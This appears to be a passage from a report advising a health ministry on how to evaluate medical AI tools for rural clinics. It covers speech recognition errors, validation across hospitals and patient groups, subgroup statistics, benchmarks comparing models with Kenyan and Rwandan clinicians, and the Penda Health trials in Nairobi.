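The Hausa speakers were mostly young adults reading aloud in quiet rooms, so speech recognition errors would probably be more common in a crowded clinic. Nurses may also mix languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that errors in mixed English and Yoruba speech peaked where speakers switched into Yoruba. Accuracy can also differ between speakers of the same language. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of home healthcare in which one system's median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White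 patients.

Word error rates can also exaggerate the problem. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) measured a word error rate of 78.8% for Yoruba but a character error rate of only 30.5%, because one wrong letter or tone mark makes a whole word count as wrong. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), people who checked a Hausa recogniser found that several supposed errors were differences in spelling or special characters that didn't change the meaning.

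Small transcription errors can be dangerous. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, commercial systems transcribing English turned "hypothyroidism" into "hyperthyroidism" and a creatinine level of 0.57 into 9.57, which would suggest severe kidney failure. Short replies are also prone to error. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) gives the example of a recogniser transcribing the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter C. The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports that two major systems misrecognised sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" more than 90% of the time.

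The ministry should therefore count errors in drug names, doses, numbers, body parts and words such as "not" separately from the overall error rate. Until those errors are rare, the app could show or read back the transcript for the nurse to confirm before the model answers.

### Running the test on the clinic's device

The ministry needs to test the exact system nurses will use, in the language they will use, on their own phones. It should record the model file, the compression method, any fine-tuning, the app's built-in instructions, the speech recogniser and the phone model. The test should include the weakest phone in use, with mobile data switched off and the nurse's usual apps installed.

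If the full system does badly, comparing a few versions on the same questions can show where the loss occurs:

| Version tested | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|
| Frontier model, typed English | – |
| Small model, uncompressed, typed English | Model size and design |
| Small model after local fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuned model, compressed, on the phone | Compression and hardware |
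| Same phone, typed local language | Language |
| Same phone, spoken local language | Speech recognition |

The last row shows how well the clinic's system performs, and the earlier rows help the ministry decide what to repair. As in the Bean trial, the size of each loss can depend on the order of the changes. Compression may do little harm in English but a lot in Hausa, so the ministry should also test the uncompressed model in the local language if it can.

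The questions should include emergencies, harmful requests and cases with an important detail missing, because fine-tuning or compression can change how a model handles these without changing its exam scores. Graders should count a timeout or a reply in the wrong language as a failure, but record it separately from a confident wrong answer. For emergencies, they should also record whether the nurse received the urgent instruction in time to act on it.

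If the local model fails the test, a clinic with an internet connection for part of the day might do better using a frontier model during those hours and paper guidelines the rest of the time. The ministry could test that arrangement with the same questions and check what nurses do when the connection drops halfway through a case.

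## Testing across hospitals and patient groups

A model can pass every test in one clinic and fail in another a few hours away, even if the nurses at both speak the same language and use the same phones. The clinics may differ in how many newborns and pregnant women they see, how common malaria is in the area, whether they run blood tests on site or send samples away, and whether nurses record every symptom or only a diagnosis.

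The effect of past access to care is harder to notice. If people in a remote district rarely got tested for tuberculosis, old records list most of them as healthy. A model trained on those records learns to predict little tuberculosis there, and a test scored against the same records will count those predictions as correct.

External validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a place that supplied none of its training data, can reveal many of these problems. Much of the evidence comes from older systems that calculate a risk score or read an image, but the causes don't depend on language, so they can affect language models too.

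### How disease frequency changes what a result means

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of sick patients, and a specificity of 90%, so it clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, the results depend heavily on how common the disease is:

| | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
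| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

The general formula is

share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

The test is equally good in both places, but if a nurse in the second one refers every flagged patient, 11 out of 12 of them make an unnecessary journey. After a few weeks of this, she may start to ignore the results. Negative results are more reliable where the disease is rare. They are wrong for 20 of 740 patients when 20% of those tested have the disease, and for 1 of 892 when 1% do.

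The ministry can put its own disease frequency into this formula for a first estimate, but sensitivity and specificity may also change. Patients in a large hospital often have advanced disease, which is easier to recognise than the early cases a rural nurse sees.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for health records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but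 the AUC in Michigan was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of stays.

The change of hospital explains only part of the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from the moment a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. An alert that follows the doctor's order for antibiotics can raise a model's measured accuracy without helping the patient.

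Still, the Epic sepsis model's performance clearly depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

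Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had done this local training. To compare them, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

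| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False alerts among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Risk score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But the last row shows that a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had waited for a score of 37, as Emory did, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Patients without sepsis were three times as likely to trigger a false alert in Oregon as at MetroHealth, but Oregon's alerts were still right more often because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

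These results show what a model can do after local training, but Wong and colleagues point out that they don't show how it would perform without that training. The model is also unreliable without a blood count, which every patient would lack in a rural clinic with no laboratory. The figures therefore leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was ready. This excluded 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan.

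The researchers also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences in accuracy except those that matched how common sepsis was in each group. Comparing patient groups within one hospital would therefore have missed the differences between hospitals.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Google built a system that detected the damage in photographs with more than 90% accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, often because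 nurses had taken them in poor light. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

An accuracy score based only on accepted photographs leaves out the patients whose photographs are rejected. Suppose a system rejects 20% of photographs and detects 90% of the eye disease in the rest. If half of the rejected patients never see a specialist, and a specialist finds every case among the other half, the programme detects 82% of the disease (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5).

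A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), had fairly encouraging results. It followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for specialists who checked the same photographs, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. The study excluded patients whose eyes staff couldn't photograph, so it shows only that accuracy held up for people with usable images. The sites also referred 31.5% of patients for eye disease, unreadable photographs or poor vision, which is a lot of work for a country with few specialists.

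### Which patients get a false all-clear

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that models missed disease more often in some patient groups, within the same data collections used to train them. They used three large US collections with 707,626 images in total and measured how often a model labelled a sick patient "no finding". In the collection with the most information about patients, this happened more often to women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The error rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, models wrongly labelled Hispanic women "no finding" more often than white women.

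The models were less accurate for these groups but gave them fewer false diagnoses of disease, so they leaned towards calling these patients healthy. Doctors have historically underdiagnosed some of the same groups, and the labels came from software that read doctors' reports. If a doctor missed a disease, a model that missed it too would count as correct, so the true gaps could differ from the measured ones.

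How unfair a model looks depends on how its errors are measured. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that sick young people were more likely than sick older people to get a false all-clear, but that an all-clear was more reliable for young people because few of them were sick. In an invented example, a model clears 90% of healthy people in both age groups but misses 30% of sick young people and 20% of sick old people. If 5% of the young and 50% of the old are sick, the all-clear is wrong for about 2% of the young people cleared and 18% of the old. The ministry should choose its measure by the harm it most wants to prevent. For a model used to decide who can go home, the most important measure is probably the share of sick patients it clears.

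The pattern was different in one of the three collections, where men and people over 80 fared worst. But the researchers had only 37 "no finding" cases for the over-80s. They also warn that their results may not hold where racial identity or health insurance works differently. Before adopting American categories, the ministry should ask which groups in its own country have had poor care.

Newer and larger models have not removed these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text. The rate of false all-clears differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 cases, so small samples can't explain the difference.

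Training data for skin disease algorithms can leave out some patients. Daneshjou and colleagues built a set of images with a range of skin tones and confirmed every diagnosis with a biopsy. In an early version of their paper, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), existing algorithms did worse on this set than on their original tests. One of them had been trained on images from the same hospitals, so a change of hospital is an unlikely explanation. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, the final paper (2022) found that accuracy was lower for darker skin and uncommon diseases, and that further training on diverse images narrowed the gap.

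*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis, estimates that AUC is 0.07 lower for darker skin. It also finds the best results in specialist clinics and the worst with smartphone images, the kind a rural nurse would take. The measurement of skin tone is also disputed. Most studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark), but *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that its inventors didn't design it as a general scale of skin tone.

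### Fairness that stays at home

Developers can train a model to have similar error rates across patient groups, and a supplier may offer the results as proof that its model is fair. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such corrections still work on images from other places. They used several correction methods to train 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from Boston, then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

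The corrections worked well on the Boston images, often with little loss of accuracy. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too. Fairness was much less predictable. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, such as fluid around the lungs paired with age. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak.

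A simple sum explains how a fair model can become unfair:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old one + (rise in errors for women − rise in errors for men)

One model trained on images from Stanford had almost the same rate of false all-clears for women and men there. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

X-ray models can detect a patient's age, sex and race from the image, and may use them as a shortcut instead of looking for disease. When Yang and colleagues chose a model without seeing data from the new hospitals, picking one that retained little of this information worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap between patient groups in Boston. Developers can select models this way if they can examine the models' internals. A ministry that buys a finished product doesn't have that access,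 so it needs to measure the gap on its own patients.

Better training data may also help. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) used image generators to create extra training examples of under-represented groups and conditions. The ministry would still have to test the resulting model on real patients, since generated images may show a rare disease incorrectly.

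### Clinical notes from the United States and Pakistan

Hospital doctors in Pakistan generally write their notes in English, but a model trained on American notes may still struggle with them. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, fine-tuned four small medical language models either on public US data or on notes from a Pakistani network of cancer hospitals. One task was to mark every medical problem, test and treatment in a note. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of marked terms that are right) with recall (the share of correct terms that the model finds):

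F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Two of the models scored as follows:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | GatorTron | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| US notes | US notes | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| US notes | Pakistani notes | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Pakistani notes | Pakistani notes | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Pakistani notes | US notes | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Local training recovered most of the loss, and it took only 200 labelled notes, some of which the researchers kept for testing. A ministry could afford to label that many. But the models trained in Pakistan did even worse on American notes, so local training had fitted them to one hospital network's way of writing rather than making them better in general.

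Some of the drop in score may come from differences in labelling rather than differences in patients or doctors. Different people labelled the two sets of notes, and they may have followed different conventions, such as whether to include "severe" when marking "severe chest pain". If so, a model that follows the American convention would lose points on the Pakistani notes even when it identified the symptom correctly.

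GPT-3.5, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored higher on the Pakistani notes (0.91) than on the American ones (0.77) without any local training. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that its broader training made it more flexible. However, its scores may not be comparable with those of the medical models. Its recall and accuracy are identical in every test of this task, unlike any other model's, which suggests that they were calculated differently. Still, the result shows that a model's performance doesn't always fall when it is used in a poorer country.

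### X-ray answers that don't depend on the X-ray

Evaluators often check whether a model gives the same answer when they reword a question. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes a model that got an excellent score on this check for a bad reason. The researchers asked five versions of two medical vision-language models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from the United States and Spain, then repeated the questions without the images.

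On the Spanish X-rays, the model LLaVA-Rad was right 82.6% of the time and changed its answer in only 1.5% of cases when the question was reworded. But 98.5% of its answers were both stable under rewording and identical without the image. Removing the X-rays would have changed just 5 of 732 answers, so its accuracy would have been practically the same.

The correct answer was "yes" for 81% of the test questions, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 81%. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have the condition, the same model would be wrong for the other 95%.

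A model can use an image and still give the same answer without it, because the image may have confirmed its guess. A model that was always right with the image and always guessed "yes" without it would give the same answer both times in 81% of these cases. LLaVA-Rad's confidence shifted when the images were removed, so it was processing them to some extent. The 98.5% is therefore an upper limit on how often it relied on the text alone, but removing the images almost never changed its final answers.

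Training a model to be consistent can make it more likely to give the same answer when the image is removed. For the small model MedGemma, such training cut the share of American questions with unstable answers from 42.9% to 4.1%, but raised the share of answers that were stable and identical without the image from 25.5% to 78.6%. For LLaVA-Rad, however, the same kind of training lowered the share of stable answers that were identical without the image from 98.5% to 44.7% on the Spanish images.

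The check takes very little work. The ministry can run each image question once with the image and once without, and include enough cases where the right answer is "no". It could also run questions with and without a patient's written history to see whether the model uses it.

Extra information about a patient doesn't always improve a model's results. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave three general-purpose models photographs of skin problems, with and without details such as age, skin type and symptoms. The details improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on all four measures and worsened Gemini 3 Flash's on all four. A clinic that keeps thorough records might therefore need a different model from a clinic that has only the photograph.

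### The same question in simpler words

Patients with the same problem may ask about it very differently. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 60 low-risk medical questions into 4,320 prompts by varying the language (English or Chinese), register (formal or colloquial), form, framing and signs of health literacy. Health literacy here means how precisely the user phrased the question in medical terms. Five models answered, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how much important information they left out, with higher scores being worse.

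Answers to questions with signs of low health literacy scored 0.12 points worse on average. This effect is small, equivalent to about one answer in nine becoming a full point worse, but it appeared in all five models. Colloquial wording by itself made almost no difference to this score. Chinese questions got slightly more complete answers than English ones overall, although Llama 3.3 did worse in Chinese. Average scores varied much more between models, from 2.16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 2.95 for Llama 3.3, so choosing a good model matters more than correcting for the user's wording.

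Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. The weaker answers lacked explanations, warning signs and concrete next steps, which the people who phrase questions least precisely may need most. Physicians who checked only for mistakes might not notice these omissions.

Telling the models to give every user the same medical content improved average scores by 0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for Qwen3.6-Plus, but DeepSeek's became slightly worse. Xu and colleagues left out emergencies and other high-risk questions, where a missing warning would do the most harm. The ministry could test these by having nurses write each emergency case twice, once in textbook terms and once as a worried parent would describe it.

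### Why averages hide failures

Suppose the ministry tests two models on 900 adults and 100 small children:

| | Adults | Small children | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 65% | 92% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model A has the better average score, but it is wrong for more than a third of the children, so it would be a bad choice for a clinic that mostly treats children. Publications often give only the average. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review of models that combine several types of data, found that most studies don't report results by subgroup.

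Splitting the results by group can address this, but the groups soon become very small. If the ministry divides 600 test cases by sex, four age bands and three regions, it gets 24 groups with an average of 25 cases each. If a fifth of the patients are seriously ill, each group contains about five seriously ill patients. A model that catches all five could still plausibly miss up to 45% of seriously ill patients in that group.

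Published tests can also include too few cases from some patient groups to measure a model's performance precisely. Dolphin and Knowles began with 716 skin cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, but only 78 met all their requirements. About 18 of these came from people with skin types V or VI. If a model agreed with the dermatologists on 12 of those 18, its true rate of agreement could be from about 44% to 84%.

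Splitting results into groups also produces false alarms. If the ministry compares 24 groups with the average and uses the usual 5% threshold for significance, it has about a 70% chance of finding at least one apparent failure by luck, even if the model works equally well for every group. Statisticians can reduce this risk by pulling the noisy results of small groups towards the average, but this can hide a real failure in a group with few cases.

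A sensible compromise is to choose a handful of groups before looking at any results. The ministry should choose those for which it has a medical or historical reason to expect trouble, perhaps newborns, pregnant women, people with HIV and patients from districts that had no clinic until recently. It could then deliberately collect extra cases from these groups instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. To get a fair overall figure, it would weight each group's result by the group's share of real patients:

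overall accuracy = share₁ × accuracy₁ + share₂ × accuracy₂ + …

In the example above, the ministry could test 300 adults and 300 children and still calculate Model A's overall accuracy as 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%. This would test three times as many children with 400 fewer cases in total.

Some combinations, such as pregnant teenagers with HIV, will remain too rare to test separately. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 or fewer members for this reason. The ministry should list such groups as untested, so that nurses know to rely on their own judgment and ask a doctor sooner when treating these patients.

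## Comparing models with local clinicians, then measuring patient outcomes

The ministry's initial written claim was partly that nurses should make dangerous mistakes no more often with the model than they do now. Scores for the model alone can't show whether this is true. A model that misses 10% of emergencies could help in a clinic where nurses miss 20%, but could do harm where they miss 5%. The ministry needs to know how well its staff do without the model, and whether patients do better when staff have it.

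Researchers in Rwanda and Kenya have compared models with clinicians on locally written cases, and the models outperformed the clinicians by a wide margin. Studies in working clinics have found much smaller benefits.

### Questions from Rwandan health workers

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Software transcribed the recordings, and linguists corrected the transcripts. Nurses kept 5,609 of the 7,143 questions and rejected the rest, for example because they were inaudible or lacked information a clinician would need.

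Local general practitioners, senior nurses and five models wrote answers to the questions. For a random sample of the questions, experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including likely harm and understanding of the local context. The final analysis covered 506 questions. In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53 and the medical model Meditron-70B 3.99. Every model scored higher than the clinicians on every quality, and Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. The clinicians scored about 4.0 for leaving out irrelevant material, but only 3.3 to 3.4 for including everything important.

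The models were tested in Kinyarwanda on 105 of the questions. Meditron produced nothing usable, and the other four scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians. This drop is encouraging compared with the losses other researchers measured in Zulu and Hausa, although it could partly reflect easier or harder questions, because the Kinyarwanda questions were not the ones used in English. The average excludes Meditron. A clinic relying on speech input would also face the recognition errors that the linguists had removed.

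### Vignettes from Kenyan nurses

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, ran a similar comparison in English. They sampled 507 vignettes from a collection that 145 Kenyan nurses had written about their own work. Kenyan doctors answered them, as did GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Six experienced family physicians scored the answers without being told who or what had written them:

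| Quality, scored from 1 to 5 | Doctors | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Avoids unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Avoids demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The models scored higher than the doctors on nine of the 11 qualities and about the same on the other two. Even MedGemma, which can run on modest hardware, scored well above the doctors. MedGemma's result covers only English, since a version of it timed out on most questions in the Hausa study.

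### Why the doctors scored so low

More than half of the 51 doctors had less than a year of experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose junior doctors because they often supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics. They are therefore a reasonable comparison for a nurse deciding whom to ask, but their inexperience makes them a poor basis for claims about doctors in general.

Mwaniki and colleagues also state that the doctors' task was not equivalent to the models'. The doctors wrote by hand, usually for 10 to 15 minutes per vignette, as if advising a nurse who already knew her job. The models were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors' median answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini.

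Suppose a nurse asks about a feverish baby with a bulging soft spot on its head. A doctor might write, "Probably meningitis. Give the first antibiotic dose now and send to hospital." A model might give the same instruction, then add other possible diagnoses, monitoring advice and what to tell the mother. A grader looking for omissions will prefer the model's answer. But a nurse reading 200 words a minute would need about five minutes to read a 1,015-word answer, so the doctor's may get the baby to hospital sooner.

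Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. DeepSeek's answers were little more than a third as long as Gemini's but scored about as well, so length alone didn't raise the models' scores much. The graders also rated the doctors' advice as more likely to cause harm, and some of it probably was. However, the graders often disagreed with each other. Their kappas ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for models' answers, depending on the quality being rated and the model. The difference in style may also have revealed which answers came from a model.

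A fairer comparison would give doctors and models the same word limit and ask graders whether a nurse who followed each answer would do the right thing next. Still, the existing results suggest that a good model could give a nurse who has nobody to call at night more complete written advice than a junior doctor would, if she describes the patient fully. Both research teams screened out incomplete questions, so neither tested what happens when the description is incomplete.

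### A safety score that every model passed

Earlier African benchmarks relied on exam questions. Rutunda and colleagues describe AfriMed-QA as the first large set of African medical multiple-choice questions in English, and report that models performed differently on it than on US exam questions. A more recent test is closer to the ministry's problem because it covers decisions about which patients to refer.

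Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *IyàwóBench*, generated 200 artificial cases of fever, using statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 Nigerian health centres. A model has to choose between emergency referral, referral the same day and treatment at the centre. The safety score is the share of the 100 emergencies that the model did not assign to treatment at the centre. The table adds an imaginary rule for comparison:

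| System | Correct choices | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% | 100% |
| Imaginary rule: always refer as an emergency | 50.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.5% | 100% |

Two of the Llama models made fewer correct choices than a rule that uses no information about the patient. Qwen and GPT-OSS almost never answered in the required format, possibly because the 150-token limit cut them off before they reached a decision. The scoring counted unreadable answers to emergency cases as safe, so a perfect safety score is weak evidence that a model is safe. The score also leaves out unnecessary referrals, which mean a day's travel for a family when the hospital is far away.

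One author set the correct answers, and no panel of physicians checked them. The paper discloses that its author founded a clinical product that runs on Claude Sonnet. The paper concludes that systems with built-in guidelines outperform general models, but the test can't show this because every model received the same prompt.

### What clinicians did with an early tool in Nairobi

The most detailed evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the details of a visit to GPT-4o and returned its advice.

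In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used this tool. The advice followed local guidelines 99% of the time, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Some mistakes were specific to the local setting. The model read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

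Clinicians did not reliably reject harmful advice. They fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, though follow-up found no patients injured by them. The physicians had found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, and the tool's advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 visits. More visits became safer than became more dangerous, but clinicians left most existing risks in place. In 62% of visits, they changed nothing in response to the tool.

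### Fewer errors in nearly 40,000 visits

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. When a clinician finishes a section of the record, GPT-4o checks it and returns a green tick, a yellow suggestion or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given the rebuilt tool to half the clinicians.

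A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions. The number of visits needed to avoid one error gives the absolute rates:

visits per error avoided = 1 ÷ (error rate without the tool − error rate with it)

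| | Without the tool | With the tool | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | about 35% | about 29% | 18 |
| Treatment errors | about 57% | about 49% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits is a large benefit for a cheap tool, but about half of the visits still included a treatment error.

The benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many red ones unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. After Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

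The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The physicians judged only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may reflect better record-keeping. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employed several of its authors. When OpenAI's models did the rating, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate may be larger because clinicians had already revised their notes to address a language model's feedback.

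Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. In a call about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Perhaps some patients wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and looked for one elsewhere when the clinician refused. A ministry that counted visits to other clinics as failures could penalise good prescribing.

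### The randomised trial at Penda

A randomised trial began at Penda in April 2025, four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers and randomly assigned 52 of the officers to have the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians who didn't know the patient's group judged each reported event.

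Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). Researchers usually compare such results with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (failures ÷ successes with the tool) ÷ (failures ÷ successes without it)

The raw figures give a ratio of (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08, which means outcomes were slightly worse with the tool. Adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers gives an estimated odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference is not statistically significant.

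### How the adjustment reversed the result

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen. The first clinic treats sicker patients, and most of its clinicians have the tool:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 fail (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 fail (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 fail (1.2%) |
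| Both clinics together | 99 of 4,000 fail (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 fail (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most of the patients treated with it were in the clinic where failure was more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The real trial had a similar imbalance. The researchers randomised clinical officers, who work in different clinics and see different numbers of patients. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients treated with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but this imbalance and differences between individual officers are likely causes.

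The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, though it relies on a statistical model and on fewer than 200 failures spread over 16 clinics. The estimates for 14 of the clinics favoured the tool, but they aren't independent, because the method estimates all the clinics together and pulls the uncertain results of small clinics towards the overall average.

The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. Each group had only about 100 failures, so the result could change noticeably if patients who became very ill were harder to reach.

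### What the interval leaves open

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to 1 caused. A large benefit in these clinics is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible and would be worthwhile at about 4 US cents per patient. They state in the summary that the tool did not reduce treatment failure, which is too strong, because the trial neither showed a reduction nor ruled one out.

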